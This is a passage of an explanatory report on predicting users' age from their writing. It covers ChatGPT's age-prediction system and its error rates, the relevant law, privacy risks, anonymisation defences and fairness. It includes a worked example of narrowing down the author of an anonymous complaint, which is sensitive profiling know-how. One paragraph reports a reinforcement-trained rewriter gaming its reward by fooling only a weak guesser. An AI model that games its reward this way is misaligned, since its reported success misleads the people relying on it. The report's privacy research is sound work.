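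The rollout began on January 20, 2026, with the European Union to follow a few weeks later. In March, OpenAI indefinitely postponed its erotica feature, adult mode, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date in September.

On August 18, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study tools for users aged 13 to 17. Users get it automatically if they state an age in that range or if the system estimates that they are under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, the global rollout would finish about two weeks after the launch.

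### The signals OpenAI names

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), published on the day of the January rollout, lists four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time, and the user's stated age. By November 2026, OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also mentioned "general topics you talk about".

Topics are content cues. Neither page mentions style cues such as slang or spelling, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system occasionally uses "language analysis".

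OpenAI has not disclosed what kind of model it uses or how much weight it gives to conversations. The model could be a weighted sum, a set of decision trees or a language model that reads the chats. In the Twitter study by Morgan-Lopez and colleagues, language predicted age much better than profile data did, but OpenAI has richer data on when and how people use ChatGPT than the researchers had on Twitter users.

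Topics can also mislead, since a father helping with algebra homework asks about much the same things as a student. TechRadar suggests that new accounts and late-night use could cause mistakes too.

### Life in teen mode and the way out

When the model predicts that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. The account stays active and has no ads. A parent with a linked account can set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and may receive an alert if, for example, the teenager discusses suicide.

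Predictions can change, so a user can lose the adult version after months of using it. OpenAI then sends an email and a prompt to verify the user's age through Persona, an identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. The ID must show the user's full name, date of birth and photo, but the user may cover the ID number.

Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. Age estimates from selfies can also be wrong, so a young-looking 19-year-old might still need to show ID.

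Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting it. Someone who doesn't want a program to infer their age from their chats can opt out by showing their face or a document to another company, though verification isn't available for every account. They can also email OpenAI to object, but OpenAI doesn't promise on its help page that this will stop the predictions.

### The 12 percent figure

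The only public error rate for OpenAI's age-prediction system comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report of March 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the Journal found that the system was "at one point" misclassifying about 12 percent of underage users as adults. The Decoder writes "at times". Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* leaves out the qualifier, which makes a past measurement sound like a fixed property of the system.

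Engadget adds that around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT every week, so a 12 percent error rate could give 12 million of them the adult version. The true number may be smaller because minors who give their real age when they sign up get the teen protections anyway, and none of the three accounts explains whether the 12 percent includes them. Nor do they explain how OpenAI knew the users' true ages, a common problem with age labels.

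A miss rate also means little without the share of adults the system wrongly flags, since a service could cut its miss rate to zero by flagging everyone. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. It gave no error rates, overall or by group, in its January post, its August announcement or its help page.

Evidence about misclassified adults is anecdotal. TechRadar reported that more than a few adult subscribers had ended up in teen mode, and that even long-standing Pro customers could be affected. Such complaints show that the error happens, but not how often, because people who are classified correctly have no reason to complain online.

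### From a predicted age to a yes or no

The simplest rule, treating everyone with a predicted age below 18 as a minor, works badly because shrinkage pulls young people's predictions up toward the average age. The earlier regression's predictions have a correlation of 0.742 with true age. In a population with an average age of 40 and a standard deviation of 15 years, its average prediction for 16-year-olds is 26.8. If the errors are normally distributed, about 88 percent of 16-year-olds get a prediction of 18 or higher and pass as adults.

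The service can raise the cutoff, but to catch 88 percent of 16-year-olds, it would have to flag everyone with a predicted age below about 35.6. That would flag about a third of the population, including 70 percent of 25-year-olds. A real system should do better, because language changes fastest in the teens and the service has other signals. But the example shows why the best cutoff for predicted age may be far from 18.

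A service can also train a classifier to estimate the probability p that a user is under 18, and flag every account with a p above some threshold. The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. Flagging an account is worthwhile when

p × (harm of missing a minor) > (1 - p) × (harm of flagging an adult)

If missing a minor is four times as bad as flagging an adult, the service should flag everyone whose probability of being a minor, p, is above 0.2. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. How bad one error is relative to the other is a value judgement that data on language cannot settle.

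Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 10 percent belong to minors. That share is roughly realistic for ChatGPT, which has about 100 million teenage users a week out of more than a billion. Suppose also that the system misses 12 percent of minors, as in the Journal's report, and flags 5 percent of adults. The 5 percent figure is an assumption.

| | Treated as a minor | Treated as an adult | Total |
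|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 88,000 | 12,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 133,000 | 867,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system correctly classifies 95 percent of adults, yet 45,000 of the 133,000 flagged accounts, or about a third, belong to adults. There are nine times as many adults as minors, so misclassifying even 5 percent of adults flags a large number of people.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The next table assumes that the classifier's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for minors and one for adults, spaced to give the error rates above.

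| Threshold | Minors treated as adults | Adults flagged | Adults' share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 31,000 | 9,000 | 12% |
| Middle (as above) | 12,000 | 45,000 | 34% |
| Low | 4,000 | 135,000 | 58% |

Going from the middle to the low threshold catches another 8,000 minors but flags another 90,000 adults, about eleven for each additional minor. The service needs a better model or more evidence about each user to reduce both errors at once.

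The middle row may also understate the share of adults among users placed in teen mode. ChatGPT doesn't need to predict the age of minors who state it truthfully, so the model's accuracy matters mainly for accounts registered to adults, where minors should be rarer. If minors hold 2 percent of a million such accounts, the model would flag 17,600 minors and 49,000 adults at the same error rates, so nearly three quarters of the flagged users would be adults.

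### A thousand prompts from a pretend 13-year-old

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, tested the system on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. The non-profit's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes how testers played young adolescents for seven days, sending about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and eventually said outright that they were 13.

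ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen experience, although its replies acknowledged the stated age. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026) quotes one reply: "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing". The language model that writes the replies had the user's age, but the separate system that classifies accounts did not act on it.

The test doesn't give an error rate, because it covered only a few accounts and adults posed as the children. The system may also need more than a week of usage before it changes a classification, as the LLM in Zaman and Garimella's study needed long chat histories to reach a stable age estimate. But a model shouldn't need a long history to use the sentence "I'm 13", even though a novelist drafting dialogue or a child borrowing a parent's account could have written it.

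The result is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated policy. The company told Fortune (2025) that ChatGPT would default to the under-18 experience if it could not confidently confirm a user's age, and in its January post it promises "a safer experience" when information is incomplete. OpenAI knew almost nothing about the test accounts when testers created them, yet the accounts began in the adult version and stayed there. Most likely, a user who states an age of 19 gets the adult version until other signals outweigh that age. If so, the default protects few of the teenagers who lie about their age, for whom prediction matters most.

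In August, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age or use ChatGPT without logging in. OpenAI has published no figures for either group. A logged-out visitor has no account history, so most of the listed signals are missing.

### YouTube, Meta and Anthropic

Biometric Update puts ChatGPT's system in the same category as the one YouTube began using in the United States in August 2025. YouTube infers age from the kinds of videos people search for and watch, and from how long they have had their account. Apart from search terms, little of this information is the user's own writing.

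In 2021 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it looked for birthday messages that mention an age, such as "Happy 21st Bday!", much as Morgan-Lopez and colleagues did on Twitter. Such a message is stronger evidence of age than slang or school topics, but it is available only if a friend writes one.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, requires its users to be adults. In December 2025 the company said that it flagged conversations in which users identified themselves as minors, reviewed them, and disabled the accounts it confirmed as belonging to minors. The statement that had no visible effect in the ChatGPT test would therefore trigger a review on Claude. Anthropic was also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs of youth in conversation. An adult mistaken for a minor can lose their account on Claude, whereas ChatGPT only restricts it.

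### What the law requires

Few laws require chatbot companies to predict users' ages from their conversations, but laws that give companies duties towards minors create pressure to do so.

**United Kingdom.** Under the Online Safety Act of 2023, services that allow pornography and some other material harmful to children have had to use "highly effective" age checks since July 2025. The regulator, Ofcom, rules out just asking users their age. Its 2025 guidance gives photo ID, credit cards and facial age estimation as examples of suitable methods, but not inference from conversations, so a company that wanted to offer erotica in Britain could not assume that a system like ChatGPT's would be enough.

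California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must make clear that the user is talking to an AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Because these duties depend on what the operator knows, the law alone gives companies little reason to find out more about users' ages. Common Sense Media notes that a newer California law will require several of ChatGPT's data and advertising settings to be off for teenagers, so a teenager misclassified as an adult would lose those protections too.

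Since December 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. Platforms may not make government ID the only way to prove age, which encourages them to use age estimation and inference. The minimum age does not apply to ChatGPT.

**United States.** COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, requires a service to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or knows that the user is under 13. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13, but a model that separates users at 18 does not by itself identify those under 13. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights described the rules for teenagers in October 2025 as a patchwork of state laws, and called for a unified approach and outside audits of OpenAI's system.

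European data protection authorities have instead emphasised the risk of intrusive age checks. Their joint board stated in February 2025 that age assurance "must be the least intrusive possible".

### Child safety against handing over documents

The child-safety argument for stronger age checks starts with how many children use chatbots. In a 2026 survey by Common Sense Media's research institute, 67 percent of American 9- to 17-year-olds said they had used AI chatbots, and 40 percent of the age group mentioned ChatGPT. Some discuss suicide or eating disorders with it. Fowler, a member of the team that ran the tests, argues that seven days is a long time for a child to go without protections, and that OpenAI should identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks.

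On this view, errors that affect adults are tolerable, which supports a low threshold for placing users in teen mode. An adult in teen mode can still use ChatGPT for work or study without verifying their age, while a child in the adult version may come to serious harm.

Critics object that many adults will not accept a restricted service, so each mistaken flag pressures someone to hand over a selfie or a document. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar wrote, "Great way to force people to upload selfies," and another threatened to cancel their subscription. In the illustrative example, 45,000 adults per million accounts must choose between proving their age and accepting restrictions, and at the low threshold 135,000 must. Those who refuse to prove their age lose access to legitimate material, such as violent scenes in a novel they are writing.

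Deleting ID photos promptly reduces the danger but does not remove it. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor may have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. The contractor had been using the photos to review appeals from users who said the platform had their age wrong. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also worries that smaller AI companies, which face less scrutiny than OpenAI, may be tempted to use age data for advertising.

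If services stopped predicting age, people would still have to show documents. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to treat every user as underage until verified as an adult. In the example, 900,000 adults would then have to verify their age to get the adult version, twenty times the 45,000 whom the model flags. Age prediction spares most adults an identity check, but it requires analysing everyone's behaviour and misses some minors.

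The value of a low threshold also depends on how well teen mode protects the minors placed in it. In Common Sense Media's tests, teen mode refused sexual roleplay, and it urged users in crisis to involve a trusted adult more often than ChatGPT had on teen accounts before the August launch. But on prompts where psychiatrists thought a crisis resource was needed, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent. Teen mode may not be the cause, since the underlying model may have changed between the two rounds of testing. Still, if the protections for correctly identified teenagers are unreliable, there is less reason to flag many more adults.

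Some improvements would not require more documents. OpenAI could act on explicit statements of age, which its chatbot already recognises, and restrict only the riskiest content while it waits for more evidence. It could also publish the share of minors it misses and the share of adults it flags as minors, measured on people whose ages it has verified. These rates would need correcting because people who choose to verify are not typical users, but outsiders could use them to start to judge whether the threshold is in the right place.

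## Privacy risks, data protection law and technical defences

Anyone can estimate a stranger's age by running a published word list or a chatbot on their old posts. This produces personal information that the writer never shared. Most people whose age a program estimates never find out, although an adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager gets an email about it and can prove their age.

### Harm without disclosure

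People rarely state their age, so the usual online privacy advice to be careful about what they state may do little to hide it. About a third of the 1.24 million ChatGPT messages that Zaman and Garimella collected contained personal information, and only 1.5 percent of those included an age. Even with such statements removed, an LLM placed about half of the users in the right age bracket.

Writers also find it hard to tell which words reveal personal information. In *Beyond PII* (2025), participants rewrote texts to block a particular inference about the author. One participant, trying to hide that an author had a business degree, cut a reference to the author's career but kept the letters "MBA". ChatGPT's rewrites blocked the inference in 50 percent of texts. Rescriber, a tool designed to replace stated personal details, blocked it in 24 percent with one setting and 12 percent with another.

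People can leave their age off a form, but they can't write without the pronouns and everyday words that a model can use to estimate it. To correct a wrong estimate, they first have to learn that it exists and then reveal their real age.

Wrong estimates also do harm. Suppose a recruiter's software ranks applicants lower if it estimates from their cover letters that they are over 50. A 55-year-old whose age it estimates correctly loses an interview because of information she deliberately left out, and so does a 38-year-old whose formal writing makes the estimate too high. Zaman and Garimella describe the same split in their results, where the model exposed people who fitted its stereotypes and misclassified the others. A more accurate model would help only the 38-year-old.

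### Narrowing down an anonymous author

An estimated age seldom identifies anyone on its own, but combining it with estimates of other traits can come close. Suppose an employee of a hypothetical company with 8,000 staff posts an anonymous safety complaint, and a manager asks an LLM to profile the author.

| Guess about the author | Share of remaining staff who fit | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
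| None | | 8,000 |
| Works in the northern region | 5% | 400 |
| Woman | 40% | 160 |
| Under 25 | 10% | 16 |

If all three guesses are right, 16 people remain. But suppose the LLM is right about region 85 percent of the time, gender 80 percent and age group 50 percent, and its errors are unrelated. The probability that all three guesses are right is then 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.50, or 34 percent. Each of the 16 has about a 2 percent chance of being the author, which is 170 times the chance for an employee picked at random. The probability that the author is not among them is 66 percent, and a manager who questioned all 16 would then be questioning only innocent people.

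Authorship identification, which compares an anonymous text with writing by known people, can also pick out the author from a pool this small. In *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting*, Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes (2025) trained a classifier to tell 10 Yelp reviewers apart, with an F1 of 96 percent. For 28 employees of the energy company Enron, the F1 was 46 percent.

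Staab and colleagues cite research by Latanya Sweeney showing that a few attributes, such as location, gender and date of birth, are enough to uniquely identify half of the US population. They note that voter records could then supply a name. However, a text rarely reveals a full date of birth, and knowing only the year leaves roughly 365 times as many candidates.

### The objection that readers have always guessed

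Readers have always formed impressions of authors, and they are good at it. In the Dutch guessing game described earlier, the players were slightly more accurate than the program. Few people would call it a privacy violation when a reader guesses that someone posting about chemistry homework is a teenager, and people who post in public expect strangers to read what they write.

A reader who guesses an author's age from a few posts forgets the guess, but a program can read ten years of posts by a million people and store an estimate next to each account name. Its owner can then sell the list, and an entry such as "age: 34" looks like a fact to whoever buys it. Now that LLMs have made profiling cheap, it can also reach people whom nobody has a special reason to investigate. The fact that readers guess ages too is a good argument against banning guesses, but it gives little reason to oppose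 rules on storing and using them.

### Inferred data under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, so a predicted age stored with someone's account is personal data even if it is wrong. Making the prediction is usually "profiling", which Article 4 defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their health, interests or behaviour. A company needs a legal basis for profiling, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override, and it has to tell people what it is doing. The regulation does not apply to purely personal activities, so it offers little protection when someone such as an ex-partner uses a chatbot to profile a person for private reasons.

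Article 21 gives people a right to object to profiling. If someone objects, a company that relies on a legitimate interest has to stop profiling them unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. If the purpose is direct marketing, the company always has to stop. Only people who know about the profiling can use this right.

Stricter rules apply when software alone makes a decision that seriously affects someone. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check (C-203/22). It held that people can demand an explanation of how such a system used their data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but giving only a mathematical formula is not. Such an explanation is easy to give for a weighted word list. A company could tell the 28-year-old teacher from the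 earlier example that without the word "school" her predicted age would have been nine years higher. Explaining an LLM's prediction is much harder, because the explanation it generates may not reflect how it produced the result.

Article 9 prohibits, with exceptions, the processing of data that reveal especially sensitive traits, including ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and gender are not among them. The Court interpreted this article broadly in August 2022, in case C-184/20. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published parts of these declarations online, including partners' names. The Court held that a partner's name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, so Article 9 applies to publishing it. In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), it added that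 the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct.

An inferred religion or illness therefore gets the same protection as a stated one, while an inferred age gets only the ordinary rules. The broad reading also makes it unclear where Article 9 stops, because a good enough model could infer something about health or beliefs from almost any long text. A leaked draft of the European Commission's plan to amend the GDPR would have limited the article to data that reveal such traits directly, but the Commission left this limit out of the proposal it published in November 2025.

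### The proposed right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law gives people far more control over the data they provide than over the conclusions companies draw from it. For example, European regulators' guidance applies the right to correct one's data to profiles as well as to the data behind them, but a company could reply that "predicted age: 35" accurately records what its model predicted.

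Wachter and Mittelstadt want companies to justify high-risk inferences in advance. A company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are reliable. People could then challenge inferences they consider unreasonable. The recruiter's software would fail the relevance requirement however accurate it was. An age gate for a chatbot might meet that requirement, but the operator would also have to provide evidence of reliability, which OpenAI has not published.

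The proposal may not cover every predicted age, because it targets inferences that are hard to verify, and a company can verify an age by asking for a document. The EU has not adopted such a general right.

### California and the EU AI Act

California's privacy law, the CCPA, defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's characteristics, preferences or behaviour. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see these inferences even if they were derived from public information, though the business need not reveal trade secrets. The ordinary right to deletion is narrower, because it covers only data that the business collected from the person.

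Since August 2026, data brokers have also had to act on deletion requests that Californians send through a single state website, and these requests cover inferences. From January 2027, businesses that leave significant decisions to software, such as decisions about jobs or loans, will often have to let people opt out.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned "biometric categorisation" systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include age or gender, but a system that uses biometric data to sort people by either may count as high-risk.

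Whether these rules cover written text depends on the definition of biometric data, which includes data about a person's behavioural characteristics. Writing style is arguably one, but the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 draw a narrower line for the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools. They count inferring emotions from the way someone types as biometric, but not inferring them from the written text. By the same logic, estimating a caller's age from a voice recording is biometric categorisation but estimating it from a transcript is not, although the two methods had similar errors on the Fisher telephone calls. The Act can still cover systems that analyse text because of what they are used for. For example, software that screens job applicants is generally high-risk whatever data it uses.

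### Why redaction leaves the signal

Organisations that share text usually remove names, addresses and numbers first. This hides stated facts from readers, but a regression can predict age without them. Suppose a model uses the frequencies of 1,000 words, each of which explains 0.05 percent of the variance in age. If the frequencies are unrelated to one another, these shares add up to 50 percent, a correlation of 0.71 between predicted and actual age. Each word alone has a correlation of only 0.02 with age, too weak for any reader to notice. If a redaction tool deletes 100 of the words, the other 900 still explain 45 percent of the variance, and the model's correlation falls only to 0.67. Real words often carry overlapping information about age, as "grandson" and "granddaughter" do, so deleting some of them may reduce accuracy even less.

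An LLM can also infer an author's age from clues left in the text after the stated age is removed. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who writes that they are 25 and were 9 when the first iPhone came out. Deleting the 25 doesn't hide their age, because the iPhone went on sale in 2007 and the writer must have been born in 1997 or 1998.

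Microsoft's Azure redaction tool lowered GPT-4's accuracy over eight attributes from 86.7 to 66.3 percent on 426 Reddit profiles. In the 2023 Reddit study, redaction helped most where the text had almost stated the attribute and least where a reader had to infer it. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) found in *GRASP* that redaction did little to hide age. A strong LLM got the age right for 76 percent of the original comments and 80 percent of the redacted ones, a small rise that is probably due to chance. On a harder set of 500 texts, redaction lowered accuracy only from 91 to 87 percent.

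Redacted text may still be personal data. The GDPR exempts anonymous information, but only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person. In September 2025 the Court of Justice considered written comments that an EU agency had passed to a consultancy under code numbers (C-413/23 P). It held that such comments can be personal data for the agency, which has the key to the codes, without being personal data for a recipient that cannot identify the authors. Inexpensive profiling makes it harder for a recipient to argue that it could not identify them.

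### Swapping the most telling words

The most direct defence against a word-count model is to change the words that affect the prediction most. In the invented model described earlier, Writer A has a predicted age of 21.8. Per 1,000 words, A uses "like" 12 times, which lowers the prediction by 6 years, and "school" twice, which lowers it by 3. If A replaces these 14 words with words that are not in the model, the prediction rises by nine years to 30.8.

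*Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) reports that Kacmarcik and Gamon happened to need the same number of changes in 2006 to make a standard attribution method misidentify who wrote the Federalist Papers.

Some words are harder to avoid than others. "Such as" cannot replace every "like", and a student asking about school has to mention it somehow. The writer also needs to know how much weight the model gives each word. Public lexicons list these weights, but if a company keeps its model private, the writer has to work from a similar model and hope that both rely on the same words.

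Gröndahl and Asokan automated the method in *Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing* (2019). Their program generates many paraphrases of a sentence and picks the one closest to a target style. In tests with five authors, it passed one author's text off as another's in up to 75 percent of cases. But the defence stopped working when they retrained the classifier on texts that the program had altered. A retrained model can give the replacement words the weights of the originals. If everyone's software turns "like" into "sort of" and "school" into "class", for example, retraining the small model can return A's predicted age to about 21.8.

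Random replacements were more robust. For example, if software randomly picks "school" or "class" each time either word appears in anyone's text, a person's choice between the two words reveals nothing, although their combined count still shows how often the person writes about education.

### Stripping age from a model's representation

A company may want to keep age out of its decisions, for instance when software ranks job applications. Such software often uses a neural representation of each text, a list of numbers like those described earlier. Adversarial training adds a second model that predicts the author's age from these numbers. The first model is trained to minimise its error on its own task minus the second model's error on age, so training favours numbers from which the second model predicts age poorly.

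Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* with a model that predicts whether a tweet mentions another user. Half the tweets came from people aged 18 to 34 and half from older people, so random guessing would identify the age group correctly 50 percent of the time. Without the defence, a classifier could predict the age group from the numbers with 59.4 percent accuracy. With it, the second model's accuracy fell to about 50 percent, so the information about age seemed to be gone.

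Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new classifier on the finished numbers, and it was 57.3 percent accurate. The defence had removed only about a fifth of the advantage over guessing, while accuracy on the main task fell from 74.7 to 72.5 percent. The second model had probably performed poorly because the numbers kept changing during its training, while the new classifier trained on fixed ones.

Later methods remove whatever a weighted sum could use to predict the attribute, some of them with a mathematical guarantee. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) point out in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that a nonlinear classifier can still recover the attribute. Their method trains the numbers to be statistically independent of the attribute, while keeping enough information to rebuild the original once the attribute is added back. If training met both goals perfectly, no classifier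 could recover the attribute. In practice it only comes close, but in their tests the method kept more useful information than its competitors for a given amount of leakage.

The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else worth keeping. This is a poor assumption for age, which is correlated with work experience, retirement and having grandchildren, so removing every trace of age would remove much of that information too. The method also needs separate categories, so it would have to use age bands. Removing age from the numbers protects people only from software that uses those numbers, and anyone who has the text could still try to predict age from it.

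### Rewriting against an LLM guesser

LLMs can find subtle clues to age, so they can also help to remove them. In the 2024 study by Staab and colleagues, one LLM infers attributes of a text's author and explains its inferences, and another uses the explanation to rewrite the revealing passages. These steps repeat on each new version until the first LLM can infer nothing more or the process reaches its maximum number of rounds.

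GPT-4's accuracy over the eight attributes fell from 86.7 percent to 45.3 percent after three rounds of rewriting and 41.6 percent after five. Fifty people rated samples of the rewritten and redacted texts from 0 to 1 for how well they preserved the meaning. Rewritten texts scored 0.73 and redacted texts 0.47, but the score for rewritten texts fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

The method hid specific facts better than general ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city in 1.3 percent of cases but the right country in 46.1 percent. The LLM could also still make some correct guesses from stereotypes. After a rewrite had removed every mention that one author was a woman, it could still guess her sex because she was writing about lipstick.

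Age is one of the harder attributes to hide. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh compared several methods on synthetic comments, with the LLM GLM-5 both guessing the attributes and scoring how well the meaning survived:

| Method | Age guessed correctly | All eight attributes | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 76% | 62% | 1.00 |
| Azure redaction | 80% | 61% | 0.94 |
| Ordinary paraphrasing | 61% | 54% | 0.85 |
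| Rewriting in rounds with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61% | 37% | 0.76 |
| GRASP, best balance | 60% | 26% | 0.61 |
| GRASP, most private | 30% | 20% | 0.42 |

Claude's rewriting reduced accuracy on age no more than ordinary paraphrasing did, although it reduced accuracy over all eight attributes much more. GRASP, a small model trained for the task, reduced accuracy on age to 30 percent but lost much of the meaning. That figure may be based on only a few comments, since accuracy on place of birth at the same setting was exactly 50 percent, higher than before rewriting. On the harder set of 500 texts, accuracy on age was still 53 percent at GRASP's most private setting.

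GRASP learned by trial and error, earning a reward when a guesser failed. In one experiment, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh penalised it only when the guesser was right, and it learned to disguise clues just enough to mislead that guesser. A stronger guesser recovered them. They penalise the final version whenever the guesser is confident, right or wrong, which pushes it to delete the clue. Anyone who posts rewritten text faces a similar problem, because the text stays online while guessers improve.

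Sending a private text to an AI company for anonymisation is itself a disclosure. GRASP avoids this by running on the user's own machine, but *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that repeated rewriting by small local models tends to ruin the text. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines rewriting with a method that makes the model guessing the author's attributes refuse to answer. This cut accuracy from about 50 percent to under 5 percent on open models.

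### Noise with a formal guarantee

All of these defences can fail against a better guesser. Differential privacy offers a guarantee against every guesser, including one that retrains on altered texts. The rewriting program adds randomness, so that any output z is almost as likely to come from one text x as from any other text y:

Pr(x becomes z) ≤ e^ε × Pr(y becomes z)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. Suppose a guesser initially thinks the author is equally likely to be a teenager or a pensioner. After seeing the output, the guesser can justifiably have at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) confidence in either answer. That limit is 52.5 percent if ε is 0.1, 73 percent if ε is 1, and 99.995 percent if ε is 10.

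A small ε requires so much randomness that little of the text survives, so researchers use far larger values. In *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026) applied six methods to a short product review whose author asked the site not to share their name. With ε at 1,000, one method returned the review almost unchanged, and another turned it into a string of unrelated words. With ε at 10, one produced "I am being used by Asos" and another produced nothing. The same ε can therefore give very different levels of protection. At 1,000, the formula guarantees practically nothing, because it allows an output to be about 10⁴³⁴ times as likely from one text as from another.

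Meisenbacher and colleagues measured how well such methods protect the 10 Yelp reviewers in practice, using one classifier trained on original reviews and another retrained on rewritten ones. Their own method deletes one sentence at a time and has a language model fill the gap from the surrounding text. They ran it with and without noise and compared it with noisy paraphrasing. The last column shows how well a classifier could still sort rewritten BBC articles into five topics. All figures are F1 scores in percent.

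| Rewriting method | Author: original classifier | Author: retrained classifier | News topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 96.3 | 98.5 |
| Sentence filling, no noise | 24.9 | 70.8 | 97.0 |
| Sentence filling, ε = 2 | 43.0 | 61.0 | 96.6 |
| Sentence filling, ε = 1.33 | 25.3 | 35.8 | 90.0 |
| Paraphrasing, ε = 2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 88.2 |
| Paraphrasing, ε = 1.33 | 17.1 | 19.0 | 29.3 |

Rewriting without noise is a strong defence against a classifier that has not trained on rewritten text, but most of the protection disappears once the classifier is retrained. The LLM rewriting results above may therefore overstate the protection, because they came from guessers that had not trained on rewritten text. The pattern was similar but weaker for gender in Trustpilot reviews, where rewriting without noise lowered the F1 from 72.5 to 60.2 percent and retraining raised it to 65.5. Neither this study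 nor the one by Li and colleagues tested age.

Noisy paraphrasing withstood retraining, but its formal guarantee is still almost meaningless. ε applies to each word or piece of a word, and the values add up, so a review of 100 pieces at ε = 2 has a total of 200. The protection comes from the damage that paraphrasing does to the text. Perplexity, which measures how unnatural a text looks to a language model, rose from 24 for the original BBC articles to 809 at ε = 2. A researcher could still sort such articles by topic, but few people would want to post a review that reads so unnaturally.

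## Fairness between groups of writers

Age prediction may be less accurate for some groups of writers, such as women, speakers of a dialect or people writing in a second language. The average error over all writers does not show such differences. A model can also treat two groups equally by one measure and unequally by another.

### What equal error could mean

Here are a model's predictions for four people in each of two invented groups:

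| True age | Predicted age, group A | Predicted age, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 | 12 |
| 20 | 24 | 16 |
| 21 | 17 | 17 |
| 30 | 34 | 26 |

Every prediction is off by four years, so the MAE is 4 in both groups. In group A the errors cancel out, while in group B the model predicts that everyone is four years younger than they are. Suppose a website restricts anyone whose predicted age is below 18. It correctly restricts the 16-year-old in each group, but it also wrongly restricts one of the three adults in group A and two of the three in group B. A fairness test should therefore compare the MAE, the direction of the errors, and the rates of wrongly restricted adults and missed minors.

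Group B's errors do more harm to its adults but are easier to fix, because adding four years to each of the group's predictions makes them all exactly right. No constant shift would help group A.

Errors can also differ between groups simply because the groups differ in age. Shrinkage makes predictions too high for younger groups and too low for older ones. To find out whether a model treats women and men differently, researchers have to compare women and men of the same age.

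Some kinds of equality also conflict. Suppose the age gate from the earlier example has the same error rates for two groups of users. If minors make up 10 percent of one group and 2 percent of the other, adults are about a third of the flagged accounts in the first group and nearly three quarters in the second. The service could lower the second group's share by flagging fewer people in that group, but would then miss more of its minors. It therefore has to choose between equal error rates and equal shares of adults among flagged accounts.

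### Where unequal errors come from

A group that is rare in the training data has little influence on the weights. The earlier one-word model starts at age 40 and subtracts 2 years for each use of "like" per 1,000 words. If speakers of some dialect use "like" three more times per 1,000 words than other writers of the same age, and the training data include hardly any of them, the fitted line barely changes. The model then underestimates all their ages by six years, as it did with group B.

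Age labels can hide a model's tendency to underestimate the ages of writers who use a particular dialect. If annotators guess ages from impressions and take the dialect as a sign of youth, their labels will also be too low. The model's predictions will then match the labels, and a test that uses those labels will not reveal the error.

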